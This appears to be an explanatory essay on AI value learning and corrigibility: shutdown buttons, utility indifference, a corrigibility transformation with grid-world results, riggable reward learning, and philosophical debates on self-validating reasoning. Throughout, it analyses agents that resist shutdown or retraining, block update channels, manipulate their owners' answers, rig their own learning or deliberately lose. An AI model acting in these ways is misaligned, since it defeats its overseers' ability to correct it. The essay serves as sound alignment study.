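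Priors matter even when they rule nothing out. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, two reasoners see four red balls and one white ball drawn from a barrel. One gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red, and the other gives 2/7. Both follow Bayes' rule, but they started with different beliefs about the barrel. They could eventually agree if each gives some probability to the truth, whereas a reasoner who has ruled out the truth stays wrong however many balls it sees.

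It can be hard to notice from outside that the right goal has been excluded, because the agent keeps learning. Suppose the assistant's designers listed only goals A and B, but the owner cares about C. She complains when the assistant pursues A. If a complaint is twice as likely when she wants B as when she wants A, each one doubles the odds of B. After five complaints, the odds have gone from even to 32 to 1, and the assistant is confident in the wrong goal.

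In an example from Soares and colleagues, well-meaning designers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by telling it when they are dissatisfied. The agent can learn whether opiates or stimulants give more satisfaction, but it resists anyone who tries to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because it cannot learn that maximising satisfaction was a mistake. It is uncertain about what satisfies people, but not about how to determine what is good. Demski attributes such errors to the way designers state goals: they mean that good things lie "roughly in this direction", but the loss function defines good things as "precisely this".

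The natural remedy is to give every possibility some probability, but the more hypotheses there are, the lower the probability each one starts with. After two of the six observations, the one-in-a-million hypothesis has reached only about one in ten thousand, and the agent may have to act by then. Designers also can't give a probability to a hypothesis they haven't thought of. They can set some aside for "something not on this list", but that entry has no column in the score table. It doesn't predict what the owner will do, so the agent can't tell which observations favour it.

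### Making the agent indifferent

Designers might try to remove the agent's reason to resist change. Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and they study the crudest kind of correction, a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent could get a fixed reward for shutting down, but if the reward is too low, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if the reward is too high, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing harm on purpose.

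Utility indifference adjusts the payoff so that the agent expects the same in both cases. Armstrong proposed it in 2010, and the reference article *Utility indifference* describes his report as the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, though not a successful one. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, U_N is the agent's ordinary utility function and U_S is one that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus a correction f, where

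f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

The agent calculates f separately for each first action it might take. The correction subtracts the value the agent expected from shutting down and adds the value it would have expected from carrying on.

Armstrong's 2015 paper extends the idea to changes of values. When an agent switches from function u to function v, its new utility is

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch).

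The assistant that is certain of A expects 10 if it keeps its goal. If it is retrained, it expects 2 by B's measure, so its adjusted total is 2 − 2 + 10 = 10. Because the two totals are now equal, it has no reason to refuse retraining.

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults. One is that the agent gains by arranging its own shutdown after any bad news. Suppose it will get 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10. The agent builds the arm because the correction also gives it 10 on average when the button is pressed.

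The other fault concerns the shutdown mechanism. Suppose the agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It won't do even a little extra work to make the machines obey the shutdown button, however dangerous they are, because the correction compensates it in advance for anything that goes wrong during a shutdown.

Armstrong acknowledges another drawback. Before a switch, his agent plans as though the switch will never happen, so it will sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. An assistant due to be retrained from A to B tomorrow would today use up everything needed for B if that helped A at all. He considers this part of the design, since indifference requires it.

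### The corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers a construction meant to keep the benefit of indifference without the faults that Soares and colleagues found. It first lets the agent reject any update to its goal, without penalty, each time it acts. The agent then has no reason to hide evidence or unplug the button to avoid an update.

The designers then replace the goal. For each action, the new reward is the value that the agent predicts the action would have under the original goal if it rejected updates. It gets this reward whether or not it really rejects them, plus a small bonus, δ, if it accepts:

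R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ if i = accept, and Q(s, a, reject) if i = reject.

Here s is the situation, a is the action, i is the choice about updates, and Q is the predicted long-run value under the original goal. The agent considers only its immediate reward, so it doesn't have the reason to protect its goal that later rewards would give it. Q already covers the long-run effects of the action.

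For the assistant that is certain of A, suppose that blocking the developers' update channel costs 1 point, that an update to B will arrive unless it does so, and that δ is 0.5:

| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pursue A, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Block the channel, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Block the channel, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |
| Pursue A, accept updates | 0 | 10.5 |

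Accepting the update becomes the best choice instead of the worst, and until the update arrives the assistant pursues A as well as before. Hudson proves that this holds for any goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself, as long as the world does not respond differently to the agent because of its goal. The designers can also give the reward after the agent chooses an action but before it acts, so that tampering with its own beliefs comes too late to raise the reward.

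Hudson tested the construction in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile shut it down 90 per cent of the time. One tile represented a proper shutdown command and the other an improper one. The agent could press a button to disable either tile, or ignore the proper command. Hudson trained each of five designs 64 times. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the proper shutdown in 89 per cent of runs, close to the 90 per cent in which a command was expected. A standard agent accepted it in 6 per cent of runs, and an agent given a large extra reward for accepting did so in 9 per cent. When the proper tile was off, the transformed agent reached the goal every time.

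In the other world, the agent collected fruit and earned a point for each piece, ripe or unripe. Some of the unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it usually triggered an update to a policy that collected only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted 98 per cent of updates, while the standard agent accepted 5 per cent. An agent that could not reject updates learned to avoid triggering them, picking 0.33 pieces of supervised fruit on average, against 7.82 for the standard agent. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful, but less well when it was scarce. Agents trained with that reward often passed over ripe fruit beside them to look for supervised fruit.

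These are tiny worlds in which the designers could label every proper signal. Hudson calls the results preliminary and suggests tests on language models. The construction also works only if blocking an update puts the agent at some disadvantage, since the new goal does not otherwise discourage blocking. The designers can stop an agent from building successors that resist correction only if they can identify the actions that create them. The agent may also do permanent harm before anyone sends an update.

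### Which changes are good

Suppose the transformed assistant receives two updates through the approved channel. The owner sends one that corrects A to B, and a burglar who has her password sends one that makes the assistant value unlocked doors. The assistant accepts both, because each time it compares 10.5 for accepting with 10 for rejecting, and neither number depends on what the update contains. Indifference has the same gap. Armstrong proves that if his agent can choose which of two new utility functions it will switch to without losing any utility, it is indifferent between them.

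Nayebi (2026) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that corrigibility and benefit are independent in a simple game where an assistant can act, wait for a person's approval or shut down. A policy can meet the single-round conditions for corrigibility and still do harm on average, or violate them and do good on average. If the assistant always waits for approval, how much good it does depends on what the person approves.

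Nayebi's own design ranks five values in strict order: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, the task. The proof that the assistant does no net harm assumes that a person will switch it off whenever letting it act would be worse on average than shutting it down, so this person judges what is good. The values are fixed in the code, and the assistant incurs a penalty if it changes them.

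Hudson lets designers define the proper channels as widely or narrowly as they like, and Armstrong wants his agent to resist illegitimate changes while accepting the ones its program allows. In both designs, people decide beforehand which changes are legitimate. They have much less to specify than if they had to define everything that is good, and they may well get it right more often. But they still set the standard in advance, and an assistant that accepts the burglar's update has no way to notice that the update was bad.

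## Is a learning process's approval of itself evidence that it is sound?

The household assistant asked its owner a leading question, concluded from her answer that A matters, and then judged the question a good one because it had led to A. Few people would give that judgment any weight. But an agent has to use some method to examine its methods, and people also check their eyesight by looking and their reasoning by reasoning. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what such checks can establish.

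### The problem of the criterion

The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics started from the fact that people disagree. To settle a disagreement, people need a criterion that separates true beliefs from false ones. But they also disagree about criteria, and to tell whether a criterion is right they must already know which beliefs are true. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, this problem takes the form of two claims about any source of belief, K:

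1. Before anyone can know that a belief from K is true, she must know that K is reliable.
2. Before she can know that K is reliable, she must know that some beliefs from K are true.

Anyone who accepts both claims can never begin. They could check K against a second source, but the first claim applies to that source too, and eventually they will run out of sources. Likewise, the assistant can't trust its owner's answers until it knows that asking her reveals what she wants, and it can't know that until it knows what she wants.

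Roderick Chisholm, who revived the problem in the twentieth century, grouped the replies by where they begin. A methodist begins with a criterion, such as "trust the senses", and uses it to judge beliefs. A particularist begins with things she thinks she knows, such as that she has hands, and looks for criteria that fit them. A sceptic thinks neither is entitled to their starting point. Chisholm was a particularist, and he admitted that this position assumes what the sceptic disputes. Designers of a learning system have a similar choice. They can start with a rule for learning and accept the values it leads to, or start with some firm verdicts, such as "it is bad to trick the owner into saying A", and reject any rule that conflicts with them.

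### Track records

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines what happens when someone defends a source of belief by using it. Suppose a woman believes there is a goldfinch outside her window, and a friend looks and confirms it. After many such checks, she finds that 97 per cent of the beliefs were true and concludes that perception is reliable. But every check relied on somebody's senses. Using a camera would not change this, because someone has to look at the photographs. Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises from that same source. He thought it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic.

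The woman's premises are about goldfinches and the like, and don't include her conclusion that perception is reliable. But in accepting them she already treats perception as reliable, which Alston called epistemic circularity. He held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion. If a belief about a goldfinch needs only to arise from experience in the right way, she can have good grounds for her premises without first having grounds to trust perception. The argument can't persuade someone who really doubts perception, however, because that person will doubt the premises too.

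An argument that perception is reliable becomes circular if the person making it must also show that she has good grounds for every belief she uses. To show that she has good grounds for believing a tree stood in front of her, she needs a principle, such as that people may believe what their senses present unless they have reason not to. Alston argues that to defend this principle she must show that perception is reliable, which is the claim she set out to defend. This circle differs from the regress in Carroll's story of the Tortoise, where each step requires a new premise.

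Alston also saw that a good track record is weak support for a source when the source itself is used to compile it. If gazing into a crystal ball is reliable, a gazer can use the ball to compile a record that shows it. The same is true of any source, so compiling such a record doesn't show which sources deserve trust. Lynch and Silva argue that Alston was right to be uneasy about circular arguments, and that accepting them creates more problems than he realised.

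### The fuel gauge

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose fuel gauge works well although she has no evidence that it does. Each time she looks at it, she forms two beliefs, for example that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and infers that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many such occasions, she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way.

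Vogel was attacking reliabilism, the theory that a reliable process is enough to justify the beliefs it produces. Roxanne's eyesight, the gauge and generalising from many cases are all reliable, so reliabilism implies that she has learned something about the gauge, although it seems obvious that she hasn't. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen broadened the objection in 2002, arguing that knowledge of reliability comes too easily on any theory that lets a source provide knowledge before the believer knows the source is reliable.

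One might reply that Roxanne comes to know how full the tank is and that the gauge is reliable at the same time, once all her beliefs fit together well enough. James Van Cleve answered that she could still go through exactly the same steps. The reply changes when she counts as knowing but gives her no better reason to trust the gauge.

Some philosophers think reliabilism can survive the example. A reliabilist can agree that bootstrapping is illegitimate but deny that the theory allows it. Vogel gave three reasons for dismissing this reply. Briesen (2013), in *Reliabilism, bootstrapping, and epistemic circularity*, credits Weisberg with showing that one is unconvincing and argues that the other two are as well. A reliabilist can instead accept that bootstrapping provides knowledge, but Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds recent attempts to do so inadequate.

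The dispute is partly about what to call knowledge, and an engineer can leave that open. Cohen's own discussion suggests a more useful point, that Roxanne would trust her gauge even if it were bad. If the gauge were stuck on "full", she would still note each time that it read "full" and that the tank was full, so her record would be just as perfect. An engineer who learns that a process approves of itself should therefore ask how often an unsound process would do the same.

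### What self-approval is worth

Bayes' rule gives the answer in numbers. Suppose an engineer thinks a learning process is as likely to be sound as unsound. She then observes some evidence, E. Her new probability that the process is sound is

P(sound | E) = P(E | sound) × P(sound) / [P(E | sound) × P(sound) + P(E | unsound) × P(unsound)].

If sound and unsound processes both approve of themselves 95 per cent of the time, approval leaves a 0.5 probability of soundness unchanged. If unsound ones approve of themselves only 60 per cent of the time, approval raises it to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.3), or about 0.61. The table compares these cases with an independent check that 90 per cent of sound processes and 20 per cent of unsound ones pass.

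| Evidence | Rate if sound | Rate if unsound | Probability of soundness afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-approval, when unsound processes approve as often | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |
| Self-approval, when they approve less often | 95% | 60% | 0.61 |
| Passing the independent check | 90% | 20% | 0.82 |

Self-disapproval can be much stronger evidence than self-approval. In the second case, 5 per cent of sound processes and 40 per cent of unsound ones disapprove of themselves, so disapproval lowers the probability that a process is sound from 0.5 to about 0.11. Failing the independent check lowers it by the same amount. Asking a process to examine itself can therefore be worthwhile even if its approval would be weak evidence.

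Asking a process again whether it approves of itself may add no evidence that it is sound. If 60 per cent of unsound processes approve of themselves every time and the rest never do, the engineer's probability that the process is sound is 0.61 after the first approval and still 0.61 after the hundredth.

Whether unsound processes approve of themselves less often than sound ones depends on how they go wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Alvin Goldman's suggestion that the relevant kind of bad eyesight is eyesight that errs at random. People with such eyesight would notice many contradictions and stop trusting it. But eyesight that erred systematically could produce a false picture without contradictions. Similarly, an assistant that misheard its owner at random would record a preference for A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and could work out that something was wrong. But an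 assistant that always asked "You'd prefer A, wouldn't you?" would get the same answer every day and see no contradiction.

To find out that 60 per cent of unsound processes approve of themselves, the engineer must first sort a collection of processes into sound and unsound by some other means. If she relies on the process under test to do the sorting, she is in the same position as Roxanne. In practice, she might build processes with known faults and count how many still approve of themselves, though she would learn more about those faults than about ones nobody has thought of.

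The independent check is informative because 90 per cent of sound processes pass it, compared with 20 per cent of unsound ones. If the checker had learned from the same data as the process and shared most of its blind spots, so that 80 per cent of unsound processes passed, a pass would raise the probability that the process is sound only to about 0.53. The AI company Anthropic, in guidance for its Claude language models, says that trust in any person or system usually depends on direct checks, a track record, or both. A track record is independent only if something other than the system assesses its results.

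### States that confirm themselves

Unlike a gauge, an agent can make its own conclusions come true. Byrnes gave Demski the example of an AI that acts on its predictions about its own behaviour. Whether it predicts that it will stand up or stay seated, it does what it predicted, so the prediction is correct and the AI has no error to learn from.

States like these are called fixed points. If T(x) is the state an agent reaches by acting in state x and learning from the result, x is a fixed point when T(x) = x. Here there are two, and the predictions are perfectly accurate in both, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them. Byrnes thinks the human brain settles such cases with a separate system that rates expectations as good or bad. Demski raises a related worry about systems built only to predict. If many people trusted such a system, it could inadvertently make a harmful prediction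 that their reactions would fulfil, such as a forecast of a bank run that prompts depositors to withdraw their money.

Demski sees a similar danger when an AI learns rules of conduct by observing the world. The AI is part of what it observes, so it may notice patterns in its own behaviour, including silly ones from its early days, and take them for rules. It will then follow them, and its later behaviour will confirm them.

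Suppose the household assistant, by chance, mops the kitchen at three in the morning on four of its first seven nights. It concludes that this is the normal practice in the house and mops at three every night for the rest of the year, so its rule holds on 362 nights out of 365. If it had mopped at three on only three of the first seven nights, it might have adopted the opposite rule, never mopping at three, which would also have held on 362 nights. The assistant would be just as satisfied with either rule, and just as stable. A complaint from its owner could lead it to drop the rule, provided that it treats complaints as evidence against a rule rather than as another regular part of the night.

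### Circles that can catch mistakes

Some circular reasoning seems much better than Roxanne's. Yudkowsky, who admits that his own justifications are eventually circular, compares two kinds. In the first, a sheet of paper has two sentences on it, one stating that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Believing the first sentence would support the second, but nothing about helium influenced what was written. In the second kind, someone uses her brain to ask whether brains are trustworthy. She can look at where her reasoning has failed, study how brains evolved, and find specific grounds for doubt, such as that they evolved for life on the savanna and not for mathematics. Her inquiry relies on the brain she is examining, but it also takes in information that could count against trusting that brain.

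Yudkowsky adds that people do correct themselves using the beliefs and reasoning they already have. Believers who lose their faith notice, while they still believe, that their prayers go unanswered or that the doctrine contradicts itself. They don't have to empty their minds first. He advises questioning everything, including the principles one questions with, using all of one's present abilities, and then looking again with the improved principles. Unlike a frozen standard, this approach leaves every principle open to revision.

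Philosophers call a similar procedure reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman proposed it for rules of reasoning, and John Rawls, who named it, for justice. A person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases. Where they clash, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, until they fit. The assistant might hold the principle "believe what the owner says" but also judge that the owner was unhappy with last night's dinner, although she called it lovely. It could then weaken the principle to allow for politeness.

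But incompatible systems can each reach such a fit. Yudkowsky himself describes minds that expect whatever has happened most often to happen less in future. Suppose such a mind has used a method that succeeded s times and failed f times, and gives it a probability of (f + 1) / (s + f + 2) of working next time. After 98 failures and no successes, that probability is 99/100. An ordinary mind uses (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), and also reaches 99/100 after 98 successes and no failures. Judging its record by its own principles, each mind is 99 per cent confident in its method.

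The same thing can happen with values, and in far less exotic minds. In the earlier example, the assistant's owner answered "A" ninety times out of a hundred, which fitted "she cares about A and answers reliably" exactly as well as "she cares about B and her answers mislead". An assistant that started out firmly confident in either theory could build a consistent view of its owner around it. Adjusting beliefs until they fit together removes contradictions, so it catches the randomly faulty processes, but it would not rule out either of these assistants.

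Yudkowsky responds to the possibility of backward minds, which expect the opposite of what usually happens, by arguing that human minds were not drawn at random from all the coherent ones. Natural selection would have quickly eliminated creatures that thought backward. This argument uses ordinary reasoning to defend ordinary reasoning, so it won't persuade a backward mind, but it gives people a reason to think their own minds are connected to the facts.

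Alston offered a different, practical defence in later work. He argued that it is reasonable in practice for people to keep their established ways of forming beliefs, because they can't investigate anything without some such way and would find it extremely difficult to replace the ones they have. Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that this defence fails as an attempt to evaluate our sources of belief from outside, as does an appeal to coherence with the same aim. The practical defence is also weaker for an AI than for a person. Developers can train another system with a different learning process, so the difficulty of change gives them much less reason to keep the original process.

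### Where the starting values come from

Natural selection helps to explain why human beliefs about predators and cliffs are often accurate, since a creature with false beliefs about either tends to die. The accuracy of human values is harder to explain this way. Selection would favour caring for one's children if that left more descendants, whether or not it was good. So our evolutionary history may give us reason to doubt human values even though it supports human reasoning, and most proposals for value learning start from those values.

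In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) explain the worry with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was given a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief may still be true by coincidence, but she has lost her reason for holding it. In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The argument is that selection shaped our values but doesn't track what is truly good, so our values are unjustified.

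Some versions of the argument are local. Jaquet, for example, argues that the tendency to favour our own species has tribal origins that discredit it. Such an argument leaves other values intact, and these can help correct the faulty one. Global versions, such as Sharon Street's, apply to all of morality. The most ambitious imply that our values are deeply mistaken and that we have no way to correct them. Designers could not avoid this problem by telling an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, because choosing that instruction is itself a value judgement, so the argument applies to it too.

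The global argument is very controversial. Some critics object that it would discredit too many other beliefs, and Dale and Saad think the global versions are arguably the least plausible. The argument's force also depends on what values are. Nobody rejects etiquette on learning that it has a history, because people's attitudes determine what is polite. Street concludes that morality is similar, and that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would yield when applied to people's actual moral attitudes. In one simple version, the procedure is reflecting until one reaches an equilibrium. On this view, evolution helps determine the moral facts.

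This doesn't protect every value. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but the procedure would discard that belief given full information about how it evolved. Then the belief is mistaken by the procedure's own standard. The claim that moral facts depend on attitudes may itself be open to debunking.

Little of this matters for the household assistant. Whether its owner wants A or B is a fact about her, and the want is no less hers because evolution helped produce it. Dale and Saad allow that matching an assistant to its owner's preferences may be fine if the assistant can affect only her. But they think a system able to shape humanity's whole future shouldn't be bound to one person's preferences, and the origin of values matters a great deal for such a system.

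Even so, the global argument is a poor reason to replace human values as the starting point. An AI's designers would have to choose the replacement by some standard, and any standard they have is open to the same doubt. The argument is a better reason to leave the starting values open to revision, and its local versions show how that revision could work.

An AI can apply debunking arguments to its own values. It may know that people chose its initial values, and that people are imperfectly rational and often influence others in ways that have nothing to do with truth. Dale and Saad compare this to a child who comes to suspect that a strict upbringing had undue influence. The AI might also look for debunking arguments that lead to the values it prefers, much as Armstrong's agent could choose whom to ask.

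Because of such risks, Dale and Saad think it safer for an AI to revise its values too little than too much, so long as people can correct it later. Revising wrongly can make a powerful and otherwise safe system dangerous, whereas revising correctly wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. This preference favours the values the system already has, so without the possibility of later correction it would leave any early mistake in place.

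One proposal is a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. An argument that misleads one member should then fail to persuade another. In a toy version, three copies of the language model GPT-4, trained to reason from different moral theories, receive fabricated evidence that people's belief that early death is bad has a discreditable origin. They then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget.

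How much safety this adds depends on whether the members make mistakes independently. If each member would wrongly accept one bad argument in five, independently of the others, all three would accept the same bad argument less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If they all fell for the same arguments, the figure would be 20 per cent, the same as for a single member. Three copies of one model share much of their training, so they may make many of the same mistakes.

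## Can an agent that is uncertain about its values learn them fairly?

Designers who are unsure which values to give an agent can make the agent uncertain too. They give it several candidate utility functions and a rule for how evidence changes the probability of each. This is called value learning, and the household assistant, which gives A and B equal probability, is a simple example. Such an agent can discover that it was wrong about what is good. But it also acts on its conclusions, so it may benefit more from one conclusion than another.

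### Several candidate utility functions

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described a general agent of this kind. It picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_h P(h | a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h).

Here h is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and P(h | a) is the probability of that history if the agent takes action a. Each U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given h. If a history would leave the assistant 90 per cent sure of A, the assistant scores that history at 0.9 times A's score plus 0.1 times B's.

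Because the history includes the agent's own actions, the agent can raise the total either by bringing about outcomes that score well or by producing evidence for a candidate that is easy to satisfy.

The essay *Learning values versus learning knowledge* illustrates the second way with chocolate bars. An AI that only needs to know what people mean by "chocolate bar" does best with an accurate definition. An AI that has the goal of making chocolate bars and must learn the definition itself does best with one that is easy to meet, such as any collection of more than one atom. It might also keep the accurate concept under another name, because that concept is useful.

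A commenter objected that no sensible designer would separate an AI's goal from the rest of its knowledge, and that people manage with incomplete definitions all the time. The essay's author replied that connecting the goal to that knowledge is not enough, because someone must also make sure that the words in the goal come to mean what people intend. The commenter is right that only a badly designed system would arrive at the absurd definition. But "use your best understanding of the phrase" is also a rule about what counts as evidence of the goal, and the designers have to supply that rule, which is P(U | h) in Dewey's formula.

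Two versions of the rule give the household assistant very different incentives. The assistant scores 10 for pursuing A if A is what matters, and 2 for pursuing B if B is what matters. It can ask its owner an open question, which she answers truthfully, or it can steer her into saying "A".

| | Ask openly | Steer her to say A |
|---|---|---|
| Her answer defines the goal | 6 | 10 |
| Her answer is evidence of what she already wants | 6 | 5 |

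Asking openly still scores 6 under either rule. If her answer defines the goal, steering always makes A the goal, so the assistant scores 10. Even if steering lowered that score by 3 points, the assistant would still steer. If her answer is only evidence, the assistant learns nothing from a steered answer, because she would have said "A" whatever she wanted. The odds stay even, and the assistant pursues A for an expected score of ½ × 10 = 5, the same as if it had never asked.

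### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this difference precise. It studies agents that learn a reward function while trying to maximise it. These reward functions score complete histories, so they play the same role as the candidate utility functions above.

A learning process gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h) after a complete history h. Averaging the reward functions by these probabilities gives e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) × R. The process is unriggable if

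Σ_h P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the outset and from any later point. The agent's actions may then change what it learns, but they can't shift the average of what it expects to learn. Otherwise the process is riggable. When the owner's answer defines the goal, the assistant's expected probability for A is ½ if it asks openly and 1 if it steers, so that process is riggable.

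A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent learns about the reward function by learning which environment it is in. With μ for a possible environment, this means

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

The agent's actions affect which evidence it sees, but not P(R | μ), the link between the facts and the reward.

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever career the parent names. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. The same way of learning can be good or bad depending on what the parents would say:

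| The parents' answers | Kind of process |
|---|---|
| They agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

When the parents agree, it makes no difference which of them the child asks. When the child knows they disagree, it can choose its career by choosing which parent to ask. In the middle case, the chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But suppose the mother would actually say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother would then make banking certainly right, and asking the father would do the same for medicine. No single fact about the world could support both conclusions, so the process is influenceable.

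Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that someone who updates by Bayes' rule can't expect her probabilities to move in a particular direction. In 2015, Armstrong proposed a condition called conservation of expected ethics, which required the same of an agent's probabilities for its candidate values. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of possible environments, with the same average reward function after every complete history, so an agent would behave the same way under either.

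This theorem offers limited protection. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gains when its opponent wins. The chance of a reward for a white victory is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. By the theorem, some uninfluenceable process also leads the agent to lose on purpose. The "facts" in such a process can be very contrived. In the career example, one of them makes the right reward function one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. Learning values only from facts is therefore not enough if the designers link the wrong facts to values.

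### Pointless questions and no questions

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse than another by every standard it is considering. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother costs 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking its father. Yet asking the mother is worse than asking the father under both the banker's reward and the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent maximising its value under an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of reward in this way. Any riggable process can produce this behaviour if its reward functions are replaced with suitable ones, without changing its structure.

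They also trained agents on a small grid. Money is one square north of the agent's starting square, and a stethoscope is one square south. The agent's father is one square west and its mother two squares east. The money is worth a reward of 10 to a banker, the stethoscope 1 to a doctor, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked anyone treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

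The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. Armstrong and colleagues compare it with a "counterfactual" agent, which takes the right career to be the one its mother would name if it went straight to her. They score both agents against her answer.

| The parents' answers | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|
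| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent has learned that its mother will say "banker", but it treats banking as certain only once it hears her say so. So it walks over to ask her and then comes back for the money. In the second row, it has learned that either parent would say "doctor". Until it asks, it still gives banker and doctor even odds and values the money at 5, so it takes the money without asking. In the third row, it asks its father because he is nearer, and goes wrong whenever the parents disagree.

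The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change what is in the envelope. If it is told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had nobody turned the agent on, it can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing about the reward by doing so. Similarly, the household assistant could aim at what its owner would have said if it had never spoken to her.

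Someone then has to define "asking" and "owner" precisely enough for a program, a problem Armstrong and colleagues leave open. They also note that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, since the agent can try to influence the modifications. An uninfluenceable process therefore has to be largely right from the start. Designers protect it from the agent by giving up the chance to correct it later, so the standard is frozen again.

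There may also be no settled fact for the agent to discover. Several participants in the discussion of the essay *What is ambitious value learning?* accepted that the goals a person ends up with may depend on which moral arguments she hears. If that is true of the owner, an assistant that decides which arguments she hears also helps to decide her values. The essay's author suggested starting from the person as she is now, but added that some people would find this arbitrary. It would also leave open how her values develop from there.

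### Reward as evidence

An agent could also treat reward as evidence about its values. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell propose that people learn about their values from reward, in the way they learn about anything else from evidence. The proposal is meant to solve two puzzles: where evidence about values could come from, if not from facts about the world alone, and what the brain's reward signals are for, since they affect what people value but are clearly not the values themselves.

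In their example, someone tries a dish called escamoles, enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then she hears that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of the dish's value. When she hears that they are very healthy, she raises her estimate again, this time without any reward signal, because she already values health. Later, she reflects that she has an automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth, which would explain the disgust whether or not she values the dish, so she partly reverses the earlier drop.

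Statisticians call this last step explaining away. Suppose a food is good with probability 0.5 and, independently, she has a built-in aversion to it with probability 0.3. She gets a negative reward if the food is bad, if she has the aversion, or both. After a negative reward,

P(good | negative) = (0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.15 / 0.65 ≈ 0.23.

If she then discovers that she has the aversion, the probability returns to 0.5, because she would have had the negative reward anyway. If she discovers that she doesn't have it, the probability falls to zero.

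The same reasoning would remove the vacuum cleaner's incentive to jam its dust sensor. If it treats a high reading as evidence of clean floors, a reading it knows was caused by a jam is not evidence, so it gains nothing by jamming the sensor. This works only if its model includes jams as a possible cause of high readings. Similarly, someone whose model left out aversions would have gone from 0.5 to zero at the first unpleasant taste, and learning about the aversion later would not have helped.

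Using the model also requires classifying each cause of reward as a value or as interference. Wentworth and Lorell's diner counts her disgust as interference, but another person might regard not eating insects as one of her values. The calculation can't determine which of them is right, because it starts from that classification.

### Inferring what the designers meant

A reward function that engineers wrote by hand can also serve as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) defines the problem of inferring the true reward function from the one the designers wrote (the proxy), the setting they wrote it for, and a set of possible reward functions. More usually, the agent doesn't know the true reward and simply optimises the proxy, a setup that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes formally.

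The inference needs an assumption about how designers choose. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the method assumes that they tend to pick a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is truly good in the training environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) gives a formula, which for one training environment is

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × R).

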